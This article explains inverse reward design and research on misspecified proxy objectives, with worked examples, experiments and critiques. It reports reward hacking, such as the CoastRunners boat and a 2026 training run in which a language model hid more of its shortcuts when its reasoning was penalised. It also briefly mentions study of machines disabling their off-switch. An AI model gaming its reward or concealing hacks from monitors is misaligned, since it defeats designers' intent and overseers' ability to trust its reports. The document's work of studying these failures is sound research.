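# Inverse reward design and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's research on misspecified proxy objectives

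## Why the objective given to an AI system differs from the one intended

Inverse reward design is a method in which an AI system treats the objective its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed it in 2017 with four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Three years later, he and Simon Zhuang, also at Berkeley, used a mathematical model to work out when pursuing an incomplete objective must end badly for the person who set it. Both projects start from the problem that people who build AI systems have to state a goal precisely, and what they state rarely matches what they want.

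In much of AI, the objective is given as a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world or courses of action. The system tries to maximize the total score. The reward function the designer writes is the proxy objective, and what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down, is the true objective. The 2017 paper uses the terms proxy reward and true reward, and the 2020 paper uses proxy utility and true utility.

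### Reward functions and decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made step by step. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it by five components, M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩. For a robot that has to cross a yard, S is the set of states, the squares of a grid on which the robot can stand. A is the set of actions, which are moves north, south, east or west. T gives the probability of each next state given the present state and the action; on slippery ground, a move east might succeed nine times in ten. The reward function r assigns a number to each state, and the horizon H is the number of steps the robot has. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state and at every step. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

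In the 2017 paper, the reward for a route ξ is a weighted sum of its features, r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ). The features φ(ξ) are quantities such as the number of grass squares on the route, and writing an objective means choosing their weights w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gains 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. The designer would also want it to avoid lava, with a penalty of 50 points a square. But the training environment, the setting the designer has in mind and tests in, contains no lava, so the designer never considers it. Lava therefore has a weight of zero in the proxy objective.

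| Place | Route to the target | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training yard | 6 squares of dirt | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Training yard | 3 squares of grass | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 |
| New site | 6 squares of dirt | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| New site | 3 squares of lava | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 150 = −140 |

In the yard, the two objectives give every route the same score, so no test there could have exposed the mistake. At the new site, the lava route scores highest on the proxy but disastrously on the true objective. A better planner would only find that route sooner. The MDP doesn't offer a remedy either, because it takes r as given and does not model the person who chose it.

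### Negative side effects and reward hacking

The lava example comes from the 2017 paper, in which an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, to navigate lawns and dirt paths. The failure there is slightly more complicated than a missing weight, because Alice defines the reward through the output of a perception system trained to recognise the terrain she expects. On lava, the system's classification is meaningless, so the reward is arbitrary and Rob may drive straight in.

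Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors class this as a negative side effect, meaning harm to something the objective left out. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers only a small part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an optimizer may do a great deal of damage there for a small gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues argue that disturbances are likely to be harmful on average because people have often already arranged their surroundings to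 suit themselves.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect racing performance well enough and trained an agent to maximize it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

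Rob reaches his target if he survives the lava, but the boat never finishes the race. The mistake behind the boat's behavior is also of a different kind. OpenAI's researchers knew the boat should finish, but they relied on a correlation between points and progress that held for ordinary players and broke once an optimizer maximized points alone. Amodei and colleagues connect this pattern with Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. They imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach, because more bleach normally means more cleaning, and that earns its reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

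The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a small training run at Google, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to a language model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms in that reasoning became 61% less common, while solutions with signs of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly steady.

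### The two papers and their authors

*Inverse Reward Design* appeared in 2017 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Hadfield-Menell wrote it with Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, all of them then at Berkeley. He was a doctoral student advised by Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He and his advisers also published "The Off-Switch Game" that year, a study of the incentive a machine can have to disable its own off-switch. Dragan later co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the announcement in which Google presented the safety work on that model.

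Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote the later paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI for the 2020 NeurIPS conference; 2021 is the date of the online version. Hadfield-Menell finished his doctorate with the dissertation *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose title borrows the term "principal–agent" from economics. He then returned to MIT, where he had taken his first degrees. According to his MIT page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he is now an associate professor and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group.

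Hadfield-Menell has given several reasons why objectives go wrong. One is the complexity of what people value. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he called it "unlikely, if not impossible, that we can provide a complete specification of value". Another is the reliance on what can be measured. He wrote in *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, for the Future of Life Institute, that with AI systems "you often get what you can measure", and he expects this to favour simple measures of value and draw increasing resources towards them.

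A further reason is that designers have no independent correct answer against which to check a reward function. A system's prediction of an image's pixels can be checked against the image itself. In Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, a podcast interview from around the time of his move from Berkeley to MIT, Hadfield-Menell argued that judging whether a system behaves as it should requires asking who built it and what they wanted from it.

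Even small errors can matter. Hadfield-Menell told Schmidt Sciences that goal specification is often brittle, so a slight change in how one measures a goal can greatly change behaviour. His example is a robot vacuum whose goal is to suck up as much dirt as possible. It will dump the dirt back on the clean floor to suck it up again, and its owner would often be better off with no vacuum at all. His usual minimum standard for safety is that the worst result of a badly specified goal should be no worse than having no robot. The 2020 paper similarly compares the outcome with the state of the world before the system begins.

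Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that theory and practice both supply ample evidence that a complete objective is out of reach, but their model assumes this rather than proving it. In the model, the designer cares about a certain number of attributes, which are measurable features of the world, and the proxy objective can cover only some of them. Their main real-world illustration is the ranking of posts and videos online. Platforms often rank by engagement, which they can compute from clicks and viewing time, but they have no comparable number for truthfulness or for whether people consider their time well spent. This is good evidence that objectives leave out important things in practice, and weaker evidence that they always must. Omissions are worth studying even if they are not inevitable.

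### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers had been studying a very similar problem for decades. In a principal–agent problem, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests may differ. The ideal remedy would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, proposed that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. They had released a longer version of the paper in 2018.

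Reward functions are incomplete for some of the same reasons that contracts are. Designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot think of every contingency, and negative side effects result. Both drafting and engineering take money and attention. Reward functions leave out goals that no known technique can teach, much as contracts leave out terms that no court could verify. Some gaps are deliberate. A designer may plan to revise the reward after seeing how the system behaves, just as parties to a contract may leave a matter open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Leaving such a gap is a sensible choice rather than an error, provided that the revision takes place.

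In contract theory, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents with several tasks, only some of which can be measured. A strong incentive on a measurable task draws effort away from the others, so the principal may do better by making that incentive weaker than it could be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system that focuses only on improving the measurable part of a job can do worse on the part that nobody measures.

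Their argument centres, though, on how people manage despite incomplete contracts. They return to the box and the vase and put a hired worker in the robot's place. Her contract pays her for each box she carries across the room and has no clause about vases, because there were none there when she took the job. When a vase later appears in her path, she still walks around it.

She does so because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones, which courts, custom and shared ideas of decent conduct supply. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers may hear of it, and she may feel ashamed. The robot's reward function contains only the written terms, and by default nothing supplies the implied ones.

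Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the missing norms into the robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer about the vase depends on the circumstances. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. The worker can predict what the people around her would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need a machine with a similar ability and some internal penalty for acts that it predicts people would judge wrong.

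The contract analogy has limits. A worker has her own interests, which the contract must align with the employer's. In the simple models of the 2017 and 2020 papers, the machine has only the aims its designer wrote, so any conflict comes from how the designer specified them. The analogy also predates the wide use of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text, including a good deal about what people condemn. Some of that text probably helps fill the gaps in a stated objective, but how much it helps is unclear. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract view to language models and describes its specific implications for them as underexplored. Google's training run gives some reason for caution, since a model trained on all that text still drifted towards unmentioned shortcuts under a badly aimed penalty.

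Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to the surrounding society for the terms missing from the contract. The 2017 and 2020 papers focus more on the written objective itself. In the 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what a system should infer about its designer's wishes when the designer wrote a sensible objective for one setting and the system is now in another. In the 2020 paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens to the designer if a system endlessly improves its score on an objective that omits something the designer cares about, even if the setting stays the same.

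## Inferring the intended reward from the one that was written

In the yard example, the proxy's zero weight for lava could mean that the designer judged lava harmless or that she never thought about it. A robot that knows she tested the proxy in a yard without lava has reason to doubt that weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this reasoning into a probability model.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

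Satinder Singh and colleagues formalized the designer's task in 2010 as the reward design problem. It has four parts: the true reward, a world model (an MDP without its reward function), a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each route under a given proxy. The designer wants a proxy that makes the agent's behavior score well on the true reward in that world. Singh and colleagues focused on agents of limited ability, for which the best proxy can differ from the true reward. In "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), the designer is the one with limited ability, and her proxy differs from the true reward because she makes mistakes.

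In inverse reward design, the robot knows the training environment, the available proxies, the agent model and the proxy the designer picked, and it has to infer the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up about querying the designer, points out that the candidate true rewards need not be the same set as the proxies. A designer may want something she has no way to write down.

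The key assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behavior in the training environment. With w̃ for the proxy's weights, w* for the true weights and M̃ for the training environment, the observation model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)]),

where the expectation runs over the routes ξ that the agent would take in M̃ under the proxy. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one that produces the best available behavior. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probabilities of the candidate true rewards once the robot has taken the proxy into account: P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) · P(w), where P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate beforehand.

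Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, also infers a hidden reward function, but from observed behavior. If someone steers the robot around the grass, the algorithm looks for rewards that would make that route a good one. Inverse reward design starts from a reward function that the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare their approach to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. Inverse reward design likewise interprets a proxy reward by considering what else the designer could have written.

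The inference also depends on what counts as the training environment. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave two readings. The training environment can be the place where engineers tested the system, such as a warehouse fitted out to resemble the homes a household robot will tidy. It can also be the designer's mental picture of where the system will be used, which the robot would have to estimate. He acknowledged that the model leaves out the information contained in people's choice of test settings, which they make partly to convey what they think is important.

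### A worked example

Suppose a route's features are its number of grass cells and its number of lava cells. In training, the robot can take route A, with features (0, 0), or route B, with features (2, 0). The designer can write a proxy that makes the robot take A or one that makes it take B, and β is 1. Under the true reward, each grass cell is worth −1 or +1 and each lava cell −10 or +10, and the four combinations are equally likely at the start. The designer picks the proxy that makes the robot take A.

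| Grass weight | Lava weight | True score of A | True score of B | Chance of picking A's proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1 | +10 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| +1 | −10 | 0 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| +1 | +10 | 0 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The 0.88 is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻²), and the 0.12 is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²). The robot has learned a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, whose two possible weights are still equally likely. A more skilled designer, with β = 3, would raise the probability of the two grass-averse candidates to almost 0.50 each but still leave the lava weight undetermined.

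Now the robot has to cross either one lava cell or one grass cell. Suppose the proxy's literal weights were (−1, 0).

| Planning rule | Lava cell | Grass cell | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy literally | 0 | −1 | Lava |
| Maximize the expected score | 0 | −0.76 | Lava |
| Maximize the worst score | −10 | −1 | Grass |

The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a planner that maximizes expected reward uses only the average weight for lava, which is zero, the same as in the proxy. Worst-case planning, which picks the course of action whose lowest score across the plausible true rewards is highest, does avoid the lava. It would also avoid the unfamiliar material if it were a pot of gold worth +10.

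### Computing the posterior

The の probability of picking a proxy is a fraction whose denominator is the normalizing constant. In the example, only the denominator varies between candidates, because Route A scores zero under all four and the numerator is therefore always 1. The denominator is about 1.14 for the grass-averse candidates and 8.39 for the grass-loving ones. The only evidence against the grass-loving candidates is that a designer who liked grass would have passed over a much better proxy.

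With two proxies the sum is trivial. In general the constant is

Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃) dw̃,

where φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that proxy w̃ produces. The integral covers every proxy the designer might have written, and finding φ̃ for just one of them means solving a planning problem. The constant also differs from candidate to candidate, so it does not cancel. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. It confused one of the three conference reviewers who assessed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This reviewer expected an integral over true rewards, as in the usual statement of Bayes' rule, and feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper", then revised the score after the authors clarified the section.

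Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tried two approximations. One samples a finite number of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w among the samples, which makes sense because the best behavior under w contributes the largest term to the sum.

The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over routes, raised to the power β. This makes the calculation a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. The two calculations give the same posterior in the small example but may differ in larger problems. The shortcut still keeps the central idea that a proxy is only a statement about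 good behavior in the training environment.

### Planning for the worst case

When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that maximizing expected utility is the standard rule, Hadfield-Menell replied that here it would differ little from following the proxy. Under the prior he had used, unknown terrain was as likely to be a magic carpet to the gold as to be lava. He said he and his colleagues had chosen this symmetric, bell-shaped prior out of laziness, and that a better one would allow for catastrophic failures. Filan pointed out that more extreme values wouldn't help if they were equally extreme in both directions. The prior would have to lean towards disaster. Worst-case planning builds in this pessimism without anyone having to specify how likely each disaster is. This is convenient, but it means the caution comes from the planning rule rather than from any information in the designer's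 proxy.

In practice, the planner scores routes under weights sampled from the posterior, and it can take the lowest score in two ways. A whole-path minimum totals each route's score under every sample and keeps the lowest total. A per-step minimum takes the lowest score at each step and adds these up. Suppose a route crosses one cell each of two unknown terrains. One sample rates the terrains −10 and +10, and the other rates them +10 and −10. The whole-path minimum is 0, and the per-step minimum is −20.

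The per-step rule is more pessimistic because it assumes a combination of rewards that may be worse than any single candidate. But in a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it substantially more robust. Their explanation is that the whole-path rule needs one sample that gets the worst case right for every terrain, whereas the per-step rule needs only one suitable sample per terrain. If so, part of the benefit comes from compensating for weaknesses in the sampling.

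Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The scores in the second table are relative to a route with neither grass nor lava. If they were measured relative to the lava cell instead, that cell would have the features (0, 0) and the grass cell would have (1, −1). The lava cell would then score 0 under every candidate, while the worst score for grass would be −1 − 10 = −11, so the robot would choose the lava even though only the reference point had changed. Expected-value planning avoids this problem because changing the reference point shifts every route's expected score by the same amount.

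On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell recalled that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the training behavior, so each sampled function could include an arbitrary constant. Taking the minimum therefore picked out the samples with the lowest constants instead of those that rated the route worst. The remedy is to choose an outcome to which all the samples must assign the same reward. This choice determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If the outcome is the starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average features seen in training, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in training. A third option scores each route against all the other available routes. The training average worked best in the preliminary comparison, probably because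 the test maps looked much like the training maps. Hadfield-Menell said that a designer who wants different behavior under uncertainty has to specify that behavior.

### Lavaland

The main experiments use Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The true reward is like the one in the yard example. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows the proxy literally with robots that use each of the two approximations and plan for the worst case. For each robot, they measured the share of test runs in which it touched lava.

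In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made indicators of terrain type. The side-effect condition gave it an indicator for lava that had never been active in training, so any weight on it was equally consistent with the designer's choice. The reward-hacking condition used two sensors with three indicators each. The sensors agreed throughout training, but on lava one reported the target and the other reported grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for a lava cell that is closer than the real target. The cautious robot infers that the designer could just as well have put her weights on the other sensor, so it goes to the target that both sensors report.

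In the other two conditions, the robot could not observe the terrain type directly. It saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain type, and had no indicator for lava. The intended proxy was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, a linear regression trained on 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

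Inverse reward design with worst-case planning touched lava less often than the literal robot in both indicator conditions, and the raw-observation results followed essentially the same pattern. The raw-observation results are the strongest evidence in the paper, because the robot avoided a terrain it had no concept of. Rewards that implicitly penalize lava fit the training behavior as well as the proxy did, and the planner took them into account.

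All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because a test map has many lava cells, and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as a target. Inference was harder because the classifier's labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The method had to find a linear reward that roughly matched the behavior, which was easy with raw observations, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

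The evaluation favors caution because a robot that never moved would score perfectly, and the only unfamiliar terrain in the test maps was harmful. Lavaland therefore shows that the method can avoid unfamiliar terrain, but not how much useful behavior it gives up in doing so.

### Limits of the method

The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that the prior gives some probability to that reward or to a reasonable approximation of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of encoding terrain by its red, green and blue color values. Probably no weighted sum of these three values captures the designer's preferences among grass, dirt and lava. If so, inference cannot recover the true reward, because the robot considers only the rewards in its prior.

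The model of the designer is also simple, treating her errors as random departures from the best proxy, with no systematic bias. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and assumes that the proxies are independent of one another given the true reward. But a designer with a blind spot is likely to repeat the same mistake across environments, and this calculation would count the repetitions as independent confirmation.

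Planning is another bottleneck because the inference has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is manageable on a small grid. A reviewer who recommended accepting the 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described its test worlds as "simple toy MDPs" and wanted to see a real-world problem with a reward supplied by a person. The researchers set the proxies or drew them at random instead of having a human designer write them, so the experiments did not test the assumption about how people choose proxies.

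Filan raised a different concern on AXRP: a system that guesses what its user meant is harder to predict than one that does exactly what it was told. He compared Google's search engine with Emacs, a text editor that shows what he types. Hadfield-Menell answered that for complex tasks a predictable system is often predictably bad. His answer is fair in the lava example, where a robot that takes the written reward literally is easy to predict and its behavior is disastrous. But the designer of a cautious robot still has to anticipate which situations it will treat as unfamiliar, and the robot's posterior may be hard to inspect.

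The excess caution seen in the pot of gold example also remains. "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) predicts that the solution will eventually come from using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

### Training against a set of correlated proxies

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also plan for the worst case but do not model the designer. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that policy encounters. Many reward functions meet this condition, and they train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

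The worst case has an exact formula. With rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, a new policy π is certain to score at least

r · E[R] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[R]²).

Here E[R] is the average proxy reward under π, and χ² measures how far π's pattern of visits departs from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues prove that the expression is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy if the true reward is in the set and π goes only where the reference policy goes.

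Suppose a reference policy divides its time equally among four cells with proxy rewards of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and r is 0.9. A policy that stays in the first cell has E[R] = 1 and χ² = 3, so its true reward is guaranteed to be only at least about 0.28. A policy that splits its time equally between the first two cells has the same E[R] but a χ² of 1, which raises the guarantee to 0.9. The guarantee is higher because if the true reward were low in the first cell, it would have to be high in the second to maintain the correlation.

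This coupling is the main difference from the per-step minimum of 2017, which lets every terrain take its worst value at once, and it makes the worst case less extreme. Another difference is that inverse reward design derives its candidate rewards from the designer's choice, while this approach needs someone to supply r, which nobody can measure when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring.

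Liu and colleagues also tested their method on pandemic policy, a tomato-watering grid and training a language model on a learned reward. They mainly compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. The new method remained competitive on the true reward and had better worst-case scores, which is partly to be expected because it trains on that score. In a fairer test, they sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic tasks, and the method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. A variant that assumes linear rewards did best at some correlations, but did worse when the evaluation used features it had not seen in training. Some of the advantage over ORPO comes from more careful estimation, since ORPO's worst-case scores also improved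 when they spent longer training the network that compares the two policies' visits.

Lava is a harder case for this approach because the correlation puts no limit on the true reward in places the reference policy never goes. The worst case there is arbitrarily bad, whereas the prior in the worked example limited it to −10. In principle, this should keep the system out of such places. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered them when scoring the trained policies, and reported separately how often this happened. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that their network may have missed rare ones.

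## When optimizing an incomplete objective lowers true utility

In Lavaland, the robot fails because it meets terrain its designer never considered. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, the robot meets nothing unexpected and measures everything in its objective perfectly, so any harm comes from what the objective leaves out.

### The attribute model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. The proxy utility depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and is strictly increasing in each of those. The rest are the unmentioned attributes.

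A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and a minimum value for each attribute limit which states are possible. C also rises in every attribute, so all the attributes draw on the same limited supply of money, attention or screen space.

The robot starts in a given state and moves through possible states, increasing the proxy towards its highest attainable value, or indefinitely if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, so their results apply to any algorithm that optimizes this thoroughly, but the results don't show how soon the harm occurs.

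### Where the robot ends up

Theorem 1 shows that if the robot's state converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the robot could not yet have reached its best state. In economic models, an agent with several tasks neglects the unmeasured ones for much the same reason.

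Theorem 1 leaves open whether the designer loses by this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the question with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose the floors are all 0 and the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. If the robot raises A and B equally and lowers C and D equally, it passes through these states:

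| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the path, the robot raises the designer's true utility, because revenue and engagement are scarce and giving up a little diversity yields a lot of them. After (5, 5, 5, 5), true utility falls and overoptimization begins. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the robot is giving up diversity at a rate of about seven units per unit of revenue. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and lowers true utility by 1.86. The proxy rises all the way, so someone who watched only the proxy would not see that true utility had started to fall.

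From this starting point, a proxy with any other pair of attributes would also end at 14.1. But the same robot would improve a badly run platform that starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), where true utility is 4.

### How far true utility can fall

The loss in the recommender example can't exceed this, even with lower floors, because pushing diversity below zero would make its square larger and use up the resource instead of freeing it. (Strictly, a sum of squares meets the model's assumption about C only while no attribute is negative.) The loss can be unlimited in a second example, which has two attributes x and y with x + y ≤ 0, a true utility of −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and a proxy that is just x. The best possible state is (0, 0), where true utility is −2. The robot starts at (−1, 1), where true utility is −3.09, and trades y for x until y reaches its floor, so the loss grows without limit as that floor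 is lowered.

| Floor for y | Final state (x, y) | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | −2.26 |
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.09 |
| −3 | (3, −3) | −20.1 |
| −7 | (7, −7) | −1,097 |

With a floor of −0.5 the designer gains from the robot's work. At −1 she breaks even, and below that her loss grows exponentially.

Theorem 2 is the general version. If a condition called compactness holds, for any level of true utility, any incomplete proxy and any unmentioned attribute, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that fully optimizing the proxy takes true utility to that level or below.

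Compactness is a condition on the set of states that the resource permits and that have at least a given true utility, ignoring the floors. Loosely, it means that going far enough in any direction leaves the set, because either the resource runs out or true utility drops below the given level. In the example, keeping true utility at −20 or better means that neither x nor y can fall below about −3. Since they sum to at most 0, neither can rise above about 3 either, so the set is bounded. If true utility were x + y instead, the robot could trade y for x forever while true utility stayed at 0. Compactness would then fail, and a proxy that ignores y would do no harm.

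The proof uses this boundedness. Because the set of states with a true utility of at least −20 is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score, here an x of about 3. If the floor leaves room to lower y further, the robot can do so and raise x slightly, which beats that score. A robot that optimizes fully must therefore end up with a true utility below −20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Where compactness fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy and a route along which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level, however long the robot keeps optimizing.

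Compactness is awkward to check directly, so they offer a sufficient condition in terms of sensitivity, which is how much true utility an attribute adds per unit of the resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Compactness holds if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; if an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource; and if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and approaches zero. In the exponential example, the sensitivity of x is e^(−x) and that of y is e^(−y). At the start these are 2.72 and 0.37, so moving the resource from y to x raises utility. At (3, −3) they are 0.05 and 20.1, so the same move lowers utility, but the robot continues to make it.

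This is ordinary diminishing returns, so the condition is plausible for many goods. The requirement of separate terms is less plausible, because the value of one attribute often depends on another. For example, diverse content is worth little on a platform that nobody uses.

### Floors and bounded utility

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it can hold even when the floors stop the neglected attributes from falling far enough to cause a net loss. In his example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and both attributes have a floor of 0. The robot ends near (4.25, 0), where true utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if it started at (3, 3) and a gain if it started at (2, 2), but compactness holds in both cases. Theorem 2 guarantees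 harm if some floor is low enough, but it is no evidence that real floors are that low.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true utility that is bounded below. If no state can be worse than some level, then the states at or above that level are all the states the resource permits, and these extend downwards without end. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states is unchanged and the robot goes to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

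The two objections are not equally serious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to find when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It can't be if utility is bounded, so Theorem 2 is right to exclude that case. But compactness doesn't settle whether people will end up worse off than they are now, which Neth argues is the more modest question that most people who worry about proxies want answered.

He proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if, in every possible state that maximizes true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that a robot that settles on the best state under the proxy has not maximized true utility. True utility may still be higher than it was in the starting state, as in the example with a floor of −0.5.

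Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. When it holds, the robot must leave the designer worse off (Theorem 1). In the exponential example, Actual Balance fails for a floor of −0.5 and holds for a floor of −3, which matches the outcomes. Neth's own example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Slightly less significant papers might be acceptable, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of them would make up for it.

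Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommender that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) violates it, because the state (5.77, 5.77, 0, 5.77) has no diversity but a true utility of 17.3, more than the initial 16. Optimizing the proxy A + B still makes the designer worse off, because the robot removes both diversity and well-being. The condition also assumes much of what it is meant to explain, since accepting it already requires believing that losing the unmentioned attribute would outweigh any possible gain. Its advantage over compactness is that people can debate whether it holds in a particular case without knowing about infinitely bad states.

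### What the assumptions leave out

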